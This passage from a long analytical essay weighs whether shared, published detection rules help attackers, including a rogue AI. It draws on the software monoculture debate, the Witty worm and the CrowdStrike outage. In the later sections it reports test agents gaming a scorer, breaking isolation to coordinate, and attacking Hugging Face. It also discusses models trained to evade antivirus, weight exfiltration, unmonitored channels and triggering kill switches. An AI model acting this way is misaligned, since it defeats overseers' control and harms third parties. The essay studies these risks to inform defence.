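Organisations that share a detection rule also share its gaps. The resulting losses are hard to estimate, because nobody seems to have measured them for an evasion that worked at many organisations at once. But security experts have argued since 2003 about whether it is dangerous for most computers to run the same operating system, and much of that argument also applies to detection rules.

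### The monoculture debate

In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) set off the debate over software monocultures by warning that they are dangerous and that Microsoft, which had created the largest ones, was the greatest danger. Dan Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the security company @stake after the report appeared, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

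The blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) called the extra risk of using a common product a "monoculture penalty" and gave two reasons for it. Attackers prefer to target common products, and infections of those products spread faster because a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another) is more likely to find a vulnerable machine each time it tries. The first reason matters for detection rules, since an attacker gains more from studying a rule that thousands of organisations run than one that a single bank wrote for itself. The second matters less, because an attacker who can evade a shared rule still has to break into each organisation separately.

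Some people accepted the warning but doubted that anyone could act on it. Bradner (2004) pointed out that if an organisation ran operating systems from ten vendors who shared no code, a flaw in one would put only about 10 per cent of it at risk. But he thought it would be "next to impossible" to find more than three such systems, and he called the talk of monocultures, including his own, "accurate but irrelevant".

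The US Air Force had to settle the question in practice. In 2007 it was planning to buy only desktop computers with virtually identical software, and Ken Birman and Fred Schneider of Cornell University gathered a group of experts to advise it. Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, reported their conclusions, which depend on the kind of attack:

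| Attack | What it exploits | Effect of making all computers alike |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Mistakes in how someone set up the computer | Helps defenders, because experts can check one standard setup carefully |
| Technology | Mistakes by the people who wrote the software | Helps attackers, because one attack works everywhere |
| Trust | Computers that trust others in the same group | Helps defenders, because the group has fewer different weaknesses to exploit |

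The experts advised the Air Force to go ahead. They believed that most vulnerabilities came from configuration mistakes, though they had no data on this. They expected attackers to target the software itself once those mistakes were gone, so they recommended automated diversity, in which each computer randomly changes its programs without affecting what they do, for example by arranging their memory differently. An attack that depends on one arrangement will then usually crash the program instead of taking it over. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, concluded that a monoculture combined with automated diversity is a sensible defence.

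Only part of this carries over to detection rules. A company that assembles its own rules can easily forget to collect an important log or write an exclusion that is too broad, and a well-maintained standard set would help it avoid some of those mistakes. But rearranging a program's memory does nothing against an attack disguised to evade a rule, because the gap is in what the rule describes. Two copies of Suricata with the same rules will both miss it. Schneider noted a similar limit for standards such as those behind web-based email, because a weakness in the standard itself affects every program that follows it.

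Bruce Schneier, who had signed the 2003 report, still thought monocultures were dangerous in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), but he no longer thought computers were as alike as a field of potatoes. The Storm worm infected between one and ten million of more than a billion possible victims, at most about 1 per cent. Two computers with the same operating system may have different firewalls, antivirus programs, updates and settings, any of which can stop an attack. This objection also applies to detection, because the operations centre that Teuwen and colleagues studied made similar changes to its public rules.

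Schneier also thought critics had underestimated the drawbacks of diversity. A company with two operating systems needs staff who understand both, and he would rather have one system locked down by experts than two configured by less expert staff. Most companies seem to agree. Lawfare's *The Cyber Monoculture Risk* reports that almost every American company runs a single operating system and a single email server, usually because this is cheaper.

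His remaining objection was that two or three products add very little diversity, and may make a network less secure, because an attacker can choose the weakest one. Geer later wrote in ACM Queue that whether having all computers alike helps or harms security is the "single most head-scratching question" in the subject.

Part of the disagreement disappears once we specify whose losses we mean. A bank wants to keep intruders out of its own network, while a government wants to avoid every bank failing on the same day. A simple calculation shows how much these interests can differ.

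### Random flaws

Suppose organisations are divided equally among a number of varieties of defence, and each variety has a 1 per cent chance of a fatal flaw in a given year. A flaw brings down every organisation using that variety and no others, and flaws in different varieties occur independently. The 1 per cent figure is invented for illustration.

With one variety, there is a 1 per cent chance that every organisation falls and a 99 per cent chance that none does. With ten varieties, a single flaw brings down only a tenth of the organisations, but there are ten chances for a flaw to appear. The average loss is therefore 1 per cent of organisations in both cases.

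The number of varieties does change how widely the loss varies around that average, which the standard deviation measures. With one variety, the standard deviation is √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 10 per cent of organisations. With *k* equal varieties, it is that figure divided by √*k*. The chance that at least one variety falls is 1 − 0.99ᵏ.

| Varieties | Average loss | Standard deviation | Chance that at least one falls | Chance that all fall |
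|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1% | 7% | 2% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 1% | 3% | 9.6% | Practically zero |
| 100 | 1% | 1% | 63% | Practically zero |

A second variety makes it a hundred times less likely that all organisations will be lost together, so Schneier's remark that two is little better than one looks wrong for a government that fears a total collapse. An insurer would also welcome more varieties, because it can pay a few claims at a time more easily than thousands at once.

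But variety also helps an attacker who needs only one way in. If one company runs all ten varieties on computers that trust each other, an intruder who controls one computer can easily reach the rest. The company's chance of a break-in rises from 1 per cent to 9.6 per cent, which is what Schneier and the Air Force's experts warned about. If ten separate companies each run one variety, each company's chance stays at 1 per cent.

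Two detectors can watch the same traffic. If an attack has to get past both, a gap in only one won't let it through. Using different detectors then helps the individual company as well, as it did when Asad and colleagues combined Snort and Suricata.

These results all depend on the varieties failing independently. If the same evasion often works against more than one variety, diversity protects much less. Suppose that when one variety has a fatal flaw, any other has about a 31 per cent chance of having one too, instead of 1 per cent. The standard deviation for ten varieties is then 6 per cent instead of 3 per cent, and it stays above 5.4 per cent even with a thousand varieties.

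Ordinary software provides some evidence against independence. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from the same specification so that a majority can outvote a faulty version. *Measuring Software Diversity, with Applications to Security* (Hernandez-Castro and Rossman, 2018) recounts experiments in which the versions did not fail independently, although the technique still brought some improvement.

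Competing products also have very unequal market shares. Hernandez-Castro and Rossman borrowed a measure from ecology, the effective number of species, which is the number of equally common species that would give the same diversity as the real mixture. In June 2013 Windows ran on 91.51 per cent of desktop computers, Apple's Mac system on 7.20 per cent and Linux on 1.28 per cent, which gave an effective number of only 1.386. With those shares, having three independent systems would reduce the standard deviation in the example only from 10 per cent to about 9.1, so having several products in a market can reduce it very little.

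Such measures depend on what counts as a variety. When Hernandez-Castro and Rossman treated every version of each desktop system as unrelated, the effective number rose to 3.971, but they thought the true number was probably much closer to the lower figure because the versions share so much code. Detection rules raise the same difficulty, since two products may have copied the same Sigma rule. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Risks Associated with IT Monoculture Needs Further Examination* notes that there is no agreed threshold for calling something a monoculture.

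The example also assumes that every variety is equally well made. If a company could pay experts to halve the chance of a flaw in one standard system, that system would have half the average loss of ten ordinary ones. It would still have a 0.5 per cent chance of total collapse each year, so the choice depends on how much worse it is to lose everything at once than to lose the same amount gradually.

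### An attacker who wants to make a profit

Even if flaws are random, attackers choose where to look for them, and a criminal is more likely to study a defence that protects many victims. This is the first half of the monoculture penalty. When organisations use many different defences, each one can protect too few victims to be profitable to attack, a benefit of diversity that the random example leaves out.

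Suppose an attacker can make *v* dollars from each of *N* organisations. The organisations are divided equally into *k* varieties, and finding an evasion for one variety costs *C* dollars. Each variety contains *N/k* organisations, so an attack pays as long as *Nv/k* is greater than *C*.

This example, also with invented numbers, has 10,000 organisations worth $1,000 each. It assumes that an evasion always works on every organisation in one variety and never on those in another, that the attacker has no further costs, and that nobody fixes the gap in time.

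| Varieties | Organisations in each | Income from each | Profit from each if *C* is $50,000 | Profit from each if *C* is $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | $10,000,000 | $9,950,000 | $9,999,500 |
| 10 | 1,000 | $1,000,000 | $950,000 | $999,500 |
| 200 | 50 | $50,000 | $0 | $49,500 |
| 10,000 | 1 | $1,000 | −$49,000 | $500 |

If each evasion costs $50,000, it takes 200 varieties to remove the profit. With only ten, an attacker who evaded them all would still make $9.5 million, less than 5 per cent below the profit from a single variety. In this case Schneier is right that a handful of products is little better than one, even though two products were enough to make a total collapse very unlikely.

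If the cost falls to $500, diversity no longer deters attackers, because each organisation would be worth attacking even if its defence were unique. A cost this low is plausible for some attacks. Crypting services charged as little as $15, and the Cylance bypass of 2019 cost almost nothing to reuse.

Transfer weakens the result even when evasions are expensive. With 200 varieties, a $50,000 attack only breaks even. But if each evasion also works on a tenth of the other varieties, it reaches about 21 varieties instead of one, or 1,045 organisations, and brings in $1,045,000. Adding more varieties can't solve this, because at that rate of transfer one evasion always reaches at least a tenth of all organisations. Even if all 10,000 organisations had different defences, a $50,000 attack would make a profit if its evasion worked on more than about one in 200 of the others.

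This is why the overlap between defences matters more than the number of products. The studies of that overlap didn't test evasions, so the rate of transfer could be nearer one in ten or one in 200. Testing the same evasions on many products would be a good way to measure it.

The calculation overstates how successful attackers usually are. Some victims will have local rules that catch the attack, and others won't pay. An attacker may also have to spend hours on each victim after getting in. If that work costs $600 a victim, the attacker keeps only $400 from each, and would lose money by spending $500 to evade a defence that protects a single organisation. Making each attack take more work can therefore discourage criminals even when evasions have become cheap.

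It also doesn't cover attackers who don't want money. A spy who needs one company's designs will pay $50,000 for an evasion that works only there. Someone who wants to cause damage may ignore income, as happened with a worm in 2004.

### The Witty worm

On 19 March 2004 a worm began to spread through the security products of one American vendor, Internet Security Systems (ISS). The affected products included a personal firewall called BlackICE and RealSecure, the network intrusion detection system whose secret rules Mutz and colleagues studied. The products inspected network traffic for attacks, and a flaw in the code that examined messages from a chat service let a malicious message take over the computer. In *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, Shannon and Moore (2004) tracked the outbreak by monitoring a large block of unused internet addresses, where almost any traffic was suspicious.

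Each infected computer sent 20,000 copies of the worm to random addresses, overwrote a random part of its own hard disk, and repeated this until it crashed or somebody restarted it. The worm peaked after about 45 minutes, by which time it had infected most of the roughly 12,000 vulnerable computers. After twelve hours, half of the infected computers had stopped sending copies, largely because the worm had destroyed their data.

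The number of computers Witty infected is uncertain. Mikko (2004), in *Witty once more*, a post on the security company F-Secure's blog, considered an estimate of 12,000 too low, because many infected machines were ruined before they had sent much traffic and firewalls hid others.

Running rare software gave ISS's customers almost no protection from Witty, though users of such software had often assumed that worms would pass them by. Witty could infect computers at only about one in 350,000 possible internet addresses, and its potential victims were few compared with the 75,000 to 100,000 machines that an earlier worm, SQL Slammer, had infected. But each attempt took so little effort that at its peak Witty sent more than 11 million packets a second, enough to make as many attempts in under seven minutes as there were addresses on the whole internet. The variety of software in use did protect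 everyone else, since Witty couldn't infect a computer that didn't run ISS's products.

The worm started the day after ISS announced the flaw and released a corrected version, the shortest gap that Shannon and Moore knew of. The victims had taken the precaution of buying security software, and the worm got in through that software.

Researchers disagree about how much preparation this took. Shannon and Moore saw 110 infected computers within ten seconds, far too many for one machine to have found by chance, and concluded that the attacker had used either a prepared list of targets or computers the attacker already controlled. Errata Security (2014) disagreed because some of the vulnerable products were intrusion detection systems that watched huge ranges of addresses, and a message sent to any address in the range could infect them. Many of the early victims belonged to the US Army, which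 used such systems to monitor its networks.

To test this, Errata Security traced which machine had infected which, using fragments of memory that each infected computer had accidentally copied into its messages. The traces led back to only two original victims, not the hundred or so that a list would have produced. If this is right, launching a worm against a fairly obscure product took even less preparation than Shannon and Moore thought.

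Witty exploited a mistake in the products' code rather than a gap in their rules. An evasion keeps a running security product from raising an alert, whereas Witty used the product itself to break in. A second detector may notice attacks that the first misses, but it is also one more program that can have a flaw that lets attackers in.

### The CrowdStrike outage

A faulty update, not an attacker, caused the most widespread failure of a security product. CrowdStrike's EDR product, Falcon, receives new detection content several times a day. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent its Windows customers an update meant to recognise malicious use of named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. The update crashed computers that received it in the 78 minutes before CrowdStrike corrected it at 05:27, according to the company's *Technical Details* (2024).

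The failure occurred because the new detection criteria expected 21 pieces of information about each event, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), earlier tests and updates had not revealed the mismatch because they accepted any value in the 21st field. The July update was the first to check that field for a specific value, so the software tried to read memory beyond the end of its list. Falcon runs partly in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, so the error crashed the whole computer. Macs and Linux machines kept working because they didn't use the file.

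| Measure | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Windows devices affected | 8.5 million, under 1% of the total | Microsoft |
| US hospitals with disruption detectable from outside | 759 of 2,232 (34%) | *Patient Care Technology Disruptions* |
| Losses of Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft | $5.4 billion | Parametrix |
| Share of those losses covered by insurance | 10% to 20% | Parametrix |

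The damage was far out of proportion to the number of machines affected. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) attributes this to the use of CrowdStrike by companies that run critical services. For *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, researchers scanned hospitals' internet addresses and the connections hospitals use to exchange health records. Most of the disrupted services recovered within six hours, but 43 were down for more than 48 hours.

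The financial figure comes from a model by the insurer Parametrix, not from companies' accounts. Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reports an average loss of $43.6 million per affected company, which implies that about 124 of the 500, or a quarter, suffered losses, although CrowdStrike had only about 15 per cent of the market in 2023. The outage affected all the airlines in the Fortune 500 and roughly three quarters of the top health care companies and banks. A market share across all customers can therefore badly understate how much one industry depends on a single product. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) advises insurers to spread their business across industries that rely on different providers, much as the example with random flaws suggests.

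However, the outage doesn't show that an attacker could have done the same. CrowdStrike said its own analysis and a third-party review had confirmed that attackers couldn't exploit the bug, though its *Executive Summary* (2024) gives no details of the review. The faulty file also reached computers through the company's update system. Someone who had found a way to evade Falcon would still need to get into each network separately. To reach many networks at once, they would need to take over the update system, which is a different and probably much harder attack.

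An evasion could still do harm unnoticed, unlike the outage, because customers who share a gap in detection may not find out for months while the product appears to be working normally. The outage was impossible to overlook because it crashed millions of computers, and the company corrected the file within an hour and a half. By 29 July about 99 per cent of its Windows sensors were back online.

After the outage, CrowdStrike began to release this kind of content in stages, pausing between stages to check for problems, and let customers choose when and where to install it. A bad update should now reach fewer computers before somebody stops it. But good updates also take longer to reach everyone, and customers don't have the protection of the new rules while they wait. Even a one-day delay can be too long, as it was for ISS's customers in 2004.

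## What would a rogue AI gain from standard, published defences?

A rogue AI would first face the defences of the company running it, which can monitor its actions and limit its access. If it got past those, it would face the ordinary security products of whatever organisation it attacked. Some AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, have already got past the first set of defences. An executive of the security company Mitiga writes in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that four AI developers disclosed about 30 cases between July and October 2026 in which agents took unauthorised actions during training or testing. About half of these cases reached an outside party.

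A rogue AI both acts without authorisation and resists efforts to stop it. There appears to be no published case of an AI that, on its own initiative, studied a public detection rule and used what it learned to evade detection. The evidence comes instead from people who trained AI to evade security products, and from agents that did related things without being told to.

| Possible advantage of an AI attacker | Condition it helps to meet | State of the evidence |
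|---|---|---|
| Remembering public rules from its training | Learning the defence | Inferred |
| Practising on its own copy of a product | Learning the defence | Shown, but with people directing the training |
| Producing evasions cheaply | Knowing the defence is enough | Partly shown; no comparison with human costs |
| Passing a finding to other instances at once | The same evasion works at many organisations | Shown for other findings, not for evasions of detection rules |
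| Acting before defenders change the rule | The evasion still works | Inferred |

### What an AI may already know

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text from the open web, where public detection rules are published. A capable model's training data therefore probably included many Sigma and Snort rules and articles about how they work, though developers rarely publish full lists of that data. Even if the data included a rule, the model may not be able to reproduce its exact wording. Its knowledge of the rules will also be out of date, because maintainers keep revising them.

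An AI with web access could look up the current version of the rules, as a person could. Remembering them would matter mainly to an AI whose operators had cut off its access or would notice the search.

There is better evidence that agents use published documents to predict how people will check their work. In July 2026 OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through a specified flaw. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and many of the agents given them looked for another way to pass. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated what these agents did next. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents concluded from the published paper on ExploitGym that the scorer would check how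 they had obtained their answers. They put a great deal of effort into getting around this check, which, as far as METR knows, OpenAI hadn't implemented.

A published description can therefore mislead an AI about the defence it faces, much as Sigma's root rule would mislead someone attacking a user of Stellar Cyber's narrower copy. But developers can't rely on such mistakes, because the agents would have known what they had to get around if the paper had been accurate.

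### Practising on a copy

In 2025 the security company Outflank trained an open-source language model to produce malware that Microsoft's Defender wouldn't detect. After about three months of training, the model succeeded around 8 per cent of the time, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI malware can now evade Microsoft Defender* (2025). According to the abstract of Outflank's conference talk, Core Security's *Training Specialist Models*, large AI developers restrict such uses of their models, which creates an opportunity for smaller teams.

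A success rate of 8 per cent would be poor on a live network, where any failed attempt might alert someone. It matters much less on a private copy, because the target would see only the version that worked. If attempts succeed independently, 20 of them have an 81 per cent chance of producing at least one working version, and 50 have a 98 per cent chance.

However, people chose the goal and ran the training, so the experiment doesn't show that an AI would do this by itself. Getting one piece of malware past one product is also only one step in an intrusion. But the result is from 2025, and AI models have improved a lot since.

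Luo (2026), in *Whetstones*, tested a whole sequence of actions by a small attack program, about 600 kilobytes, that had been trained on machines with real defences. In July 2026 it stole files, secured its access to a test machine and communicated with its controller. Four security products, including Defender and Suricata, were running at the time, and none detected it. Suricata was using 52,151 free rules from ET Open.

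This result is less impressive than the number of rules makes it sound. The program communicated only within a local network, while many ET Open rules describe traffic between an organisation and the internet. Luo had also turned off the feature that sends suspicious files to Microsoft for checking. The work is a single-author preprint, and Luo built both the attacker and the laboratory. Still, it suggests that a learned attacker needn't be a large language model, and that the same behaviour can evade detection by several products at once.

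### Cheaper evasions

Uetz and colleagues searched for evasions by hand. A capable AI could probably run the same search on every rule in Sigma's repository, though nobody has published such a test. If evasions took less work to find, attacking defences that few organisations use would also become worthwhile.

A rogue AI may not be looking for a profit, but it could be short of time, if its operators are likely to notice what it is doing, or of computing power. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) suggests that such an AI might have to scrounge computing power from many different devices and get past their defences. Testing thousands of evasions would use up some of that power.

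The ability to produce evasions with little effort also helps less against a robust rule. Suppose an AI is trying to copy its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, to a computer outside the company. If the model is large, the weights fill a very large file. An alert on the total amount of data leaving the company would be hard to avoid even for an AI that had read the rule, because it still has to move the data. It could send the file in small pieces over many months, but that would give defenders more time to notice other signs of the theft.

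### One finding, many instances

OpenAI intended the ExploitGym agents to work in isolation from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

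The agents divided the work. One assigned tasks to hundreds of others, and nine of the 30 agents that investigators sampled at random had received work that originated with it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the rest. A criminal gang would probably find this harder to arrange, since the person who takes the risk usually wants a share of the money.

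This is strong evidence that instances can pool what they learn, even when their developer has tried to keep them apart. But the agents were sharing ways to cheat on a test and break into one company, not ways to evade detection rules. METR also warns that its records were incomplete and that it had to analyse them using AI agents that were often unreliable.

Sharing among instances lets an attacker deal with varied defences faster. Ten groups of instances could each study a different product at the same time, and every instance could then use all ten results. The total work would still grow with the variety of defences, but the time needed might not. Sharing doesn't make organisations' defences any more alike, so an evasion that depends on one bank's exclusion will still fail at the next bank, however many instances know about it.

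Sharing also creates evidence. The agents' messages passed through OpenAI's systems, so investigators could later read them. Human attackers run a similar risk on forums that defenders monitor. A rogue AI that wanted to coordinate secretly would need an unmonitored channel, and each additional instance that used it would make the channel easier to find.

### Acting before the rule changes

More than 50 agents joined the main message board within a few hours of the first message, and the attack on Hugging Face began about three days later. Defenders often take much longer to notice a problem. The TechRadar article reports that a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach.

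These delays concern unauthorised actions in general, not evasions of a particular rule, so they are only indirect evidence that an AI could keep using an evasion until someone fixed the rule. But participants in a workshop run by NIST, the American standards institute, also warned that automated attacks and agent failures may develop faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with what AI can do.

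### What a shared defence would consist of

Proposals for collective defence against AI vary widely in how much they would standardise defences. On 27 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies published an open letter (reported in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). In OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, the signatories ask companies and governments to share tools, threat intelligence, tested playbooks and verified fixes. They are concerned with AI-enabled attacks in general, which would include attacks by people, rather than rogue AI specifically.

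The signatories want to share both verified fixes and detection rules, but the two are very different. An attacker who reads a fix gains nothing against organisations that have installed it, but might learn about the flaw and look for organisations that haven't. A playbook reveals more, because it describes what defenders will do next.

The signatories don't propose a common set of detection rules. OpenAI lists direct competitors among them, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and SentinelOne, as well as Elastic and Hugging Face. If these companies shared threat intelligence but wrote their own rules from it, their products could remain fairly different. The products would become more alike if the companies all copied the first rule published.

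AI developers also run programmes that give defenders access to their models. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access over six months through its Daybreak initiative (The Tribune, *OpenAI partners with security firms to strengthen AI-powered cyber defence*). The company announced on 17 November 2026 that NATO was also using Daybreak (The Straits Times, *Defence alliance NATO partners with OpenAI on cybersecurity*). The EU's cyber security agency ENISA and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland also have access to OpenAI's models.

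These defenders share a supplier but may not share detection rules. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes how ENISA used the models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and how Poland's response team used them to help find six in a make of router. The makers have fixed all ten. Predicting those fixes wouldn't help an attacker get around them. The risk is greater if organisations use the same model to decide which activity is suspicious, especially if the rogue AI comes from the same developer, because related models tend to make similar errors.

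Other shared defences are principles that each developer applies in its own way. In October 2026 the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which lists ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. It uses the Trump administration's term "super intelligence" for such AI. Anyone may read and redistribute the document, so it will probably be in future models' training data.

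Reading the voluntary incident practices from NIST, NSA and CISA may not help a rogue AI much. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies tell developers to expect agents to often find and exploit weaknesses in their controls. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes one of their suggestions, which is to place canaries where agents shouldn't go. A canary is a decoy that raises an alert when someone touches it. An AI that has read the practices knows that there may be canaries, but it would still find it hard to predict whether a particular company uses them and where.

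The agencies wrote the practices mainly for AI developers, which is the main criticism in the TechRadar article. The outside organisations that agents have broken into weren't training or testing any AI, and have to rely on ordinary security products. NIST now plans to update its general guidance on responding to incidents and to set up a community for organisations to share lessons. Common guidance could help the outside organisations but also make their responses more alike.

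### Extreme measures

Vermeer examines what the United States could do alone if a rogue AI had spread, or was about to spread, across the world and threatened catastrophe. He considers three options:

- exploding nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground
- shutting down the internet
- releasing specialised AI tools to compete with the rogue AI for computing power or to remove it from computers

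Neither nuclear electromagnetic pulses nor an internet shutdown looks like a reliable way to stop a rogue AI. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the Earth's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 detonations, and ordinary buildings would shield some of the equipment inside. Other countries might also mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear war. The internet has too many alternative routes to shut down completely, and a capable AI might manage without the systems people use to navigate it.

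The first two options are extremely standardised, since the same measure would hit everybody at once. An AI that had read about them could prepare, for instance by keeping backups on shielded equipment. The damage these options would do to people is a bigger objection, and keeping them secret wouldn't remove their technical limits.

The specialised tools raise the problem most similar to that of shared detection rules. One version, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would copy itself onto computers everywhere and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. Ideally it would contain a kill switch so that people could stop it after the crisis. But if every copy had the same switch, a rogue AI that learned how to trigger it could turn off the whole defence. Vermeer recognises this danger and treats the switch as optional, though the vermin would be harder to remove without it.

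One recommendation is to combine several methods, because a rogue AI may exploit the weaknesses of any single one. Gruetzemacher (2026) plans for an AI that has already escaped human control, with a framework for containing it, neutralising it and making infrastructure more resilient. Such a plan gives organisations common goals while letting them choose different ways to achieve them.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They needed above all to establish who or what was behind the attack before they could shape an international response. A standard response that starts automatically may be quick, but it could begin before anyone knows whether the attacker is an AI, a government or both.

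### What developers leave out of public reports

AI developers publish safety reports on their models but leave out some details of their safeguards. Some of these details, such as the exact conditions under which a monitor raises an alert, might help an AI or a human attacker. Developers also withhold information to protect their business. OpenAI let the METR investigators see more than a thousand full transcripts but kept the right to remove any non-public information from their report. It limited them to 30 direct excerpts of the agents' reasoning and removed some figures, citing intellectual property. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it.

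Laws and official codes allow for both motives. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI both deal with loss of control. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report on new frontier models. Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cyber security, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the full text for five years.

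Under the EU Code, signatories publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. They may leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would make their safeguards less effective if published. The EU's AI Office, which oversees the largest models, receives much fuller versions.

These exceptions make sense for details that would help someone evade a safeguard, but they also make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a redaction was necessary or just convenient.

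Some AI safety researchers also want developers to keep descriptions of safeguards out of training data. A model that wasn't trained on descriptions of a monitoring method would have to discover the method or guess that it exists, which might take time and lead to revealing mistakes. This is the only proposal here that aims to keep information from the AI without also hiding it from people.

Filtering has limits. A developer can filter its own training data but not another company's, and an AI with web access can look up what it never learned. News articles and forum posts may still repeat a description after the developer removes the original from the data. Filtering could also hurt defenders, because a model that knows nothing about detection rules will be worse at writing them. A developer might reasonably leave out descriptions of its own monitors but keep Sigma's rules, which thousands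 of organisations need help with.

The case for publishing is strongest after an incident. METR wants independent researchers to find out whether agents tried to deceive people, whether instances colluded and whether the developer's fixes address the cause (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). It accepts that a full investigation could take months but thinks a shorter one could give the public basic facts sooner. Other developers could then check their own systems for the same fault, and victims would know what to look for.

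OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to let outside experts work inside their companies, which would allow some checking without publication. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies still have considerable control over what these experts can see and what reaches the public. Anthropic will pay its first evaluator, Accenture, which is also its business partner. Such arrangements keep details away from a rogue AI, but the public must trust evaluators the developer has chosen.

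### Defenders have AI too

AI could also help defenders close gaps faster. In 2025 Microsoft announced Project Ire, a prototype agent that reverse-engineers unknown programs to determine whether they are malicious. Microsoft tested it on about 4,000 difficult files that automated systems hadn't classified, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA* (2025). If an agent like this can explain how new malware works, another could draft a detection rule from the explanation the same day.

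Writing a rule quickly is easier than deploying it safely. An attacker can discard a hundred failed evasions, but a vendor that ships one bad update may crash its customers' computers, as CrowdStrike did. Lohn lists the defender's need for reliability among nine arguments that favour the attacker, but he also lists nine that favour the defender and concludes that there is no single answer to which side AI will help more.

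Large vendors also see attacks on all their customers, while a rogue AI sees only its own attempts and whatever it can read. Vendors lose this advantage if the AI practises on a private copy of the defence, and the advantage is smaller if they collect records only of activity that raised an alert.

Unusually, Luo lets both sides adapt. The program had escaped all four existing products, but a new detector caught it 93 per cent of the time, with a false alarm rate of 3.84 per cent, which may be too high for a large organisation. When the defence hunted for the program and shut it down, none of the nine variants in one round survived. The protection didn't last, because by the fourth round one variant survived all three of its runs and completed its tasks without being caught. The experiment took place in one laboratory, so it can't show which side would adapt faster elsewhere.

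### One foothold or many?

The value of a shared weakness to a rogue AI depends on how many places the AI needs to get into. If it only needs to keep running somewhere its developer can't monitor, one place may be enough. NIST, NSA and CISA therefore ask developers to pay particular attention to any channel through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored. An AI with this goal would gain little more from an evasion that works at thousands of organisations than from one that works at a single suitable data centre. Varied defences may even help it by giving it more chances to find a weak one.

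A large model needs specialised hardware, so a dentist's office with poor security would be of little use to a rogue AI as a place to run. To deny it such a place, the defences of companies that own many AI chips matter much more than those of the average organisation.

An AI that wanted to cause widespread damage, or to survive attempts to delete it, would probably need many footholds. Shared defences would help it more than an AI that needed only a few, because one evasion could open many networks. But each foothold also adds to the risk of discovery. If defenders have a 2 per cent chance of finding any given foothold in a particular week, and these chances are independent, an AI with 100 footholds has only a 13 per cent chance that none are found that week.

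After defenders discover one intrusion, how easily they can find the others depends on how similar the intrusions are. If the AI used the same evasion everywhere, defenders could write one rule based on the first intrusion and use it to look for the other 99. If every organisation had a different defence, the AI would have needed more evasions to get in, but each discovery would help defenders less in finding the rest.

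The AI could change its methods as soon as it noticed that defenders had found one copy. Luo's program could change its own form after repeated alerts, and the four products didn't detect the new form either. Defenders who find a foothold may therefore do better to search quietly for the others before shutting it down, unless the AI is about to do serious harm.

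## How can defenders share knowledge without becoming predictable?

Organisations can share what they know about attacks without all detecting exactly the same things. For example, they could publish several sets of rules and randomly choose which set each computer runs. Attackers would then know the possible sets but not which one a particular computer is running. Organisations can also add private rules and decoys to the public rules, give each detector a secret key, or combine products with different gaps. Some of these measures fail quickly if attackers can see how the defence reacts.

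### Random checkpoints at an airport

The police at Los Angeles International Airport had too few officers to check every road into the airport all the time, so attackers could watch where the checkpoints were and plan around them. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) reports that the police used to alternate checkpoints, with each one active one day and inactive the next. Anyone who noticed the pattern could predict the next day's checkpoints. In August 2007 the police began a trial of ARMOR, a program by Pita and colleagues that schedules checkpoints at random, and in November they also began using it for dog patrols.

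ARMOR treats security as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader (the police) commits to a strategy and a follower (the attacker) responds to it. The police commit to a set of odds, and ARMOR assumes that the attacker may have learned them by watching for a long time, so only the result of each draw has to stay hidden.

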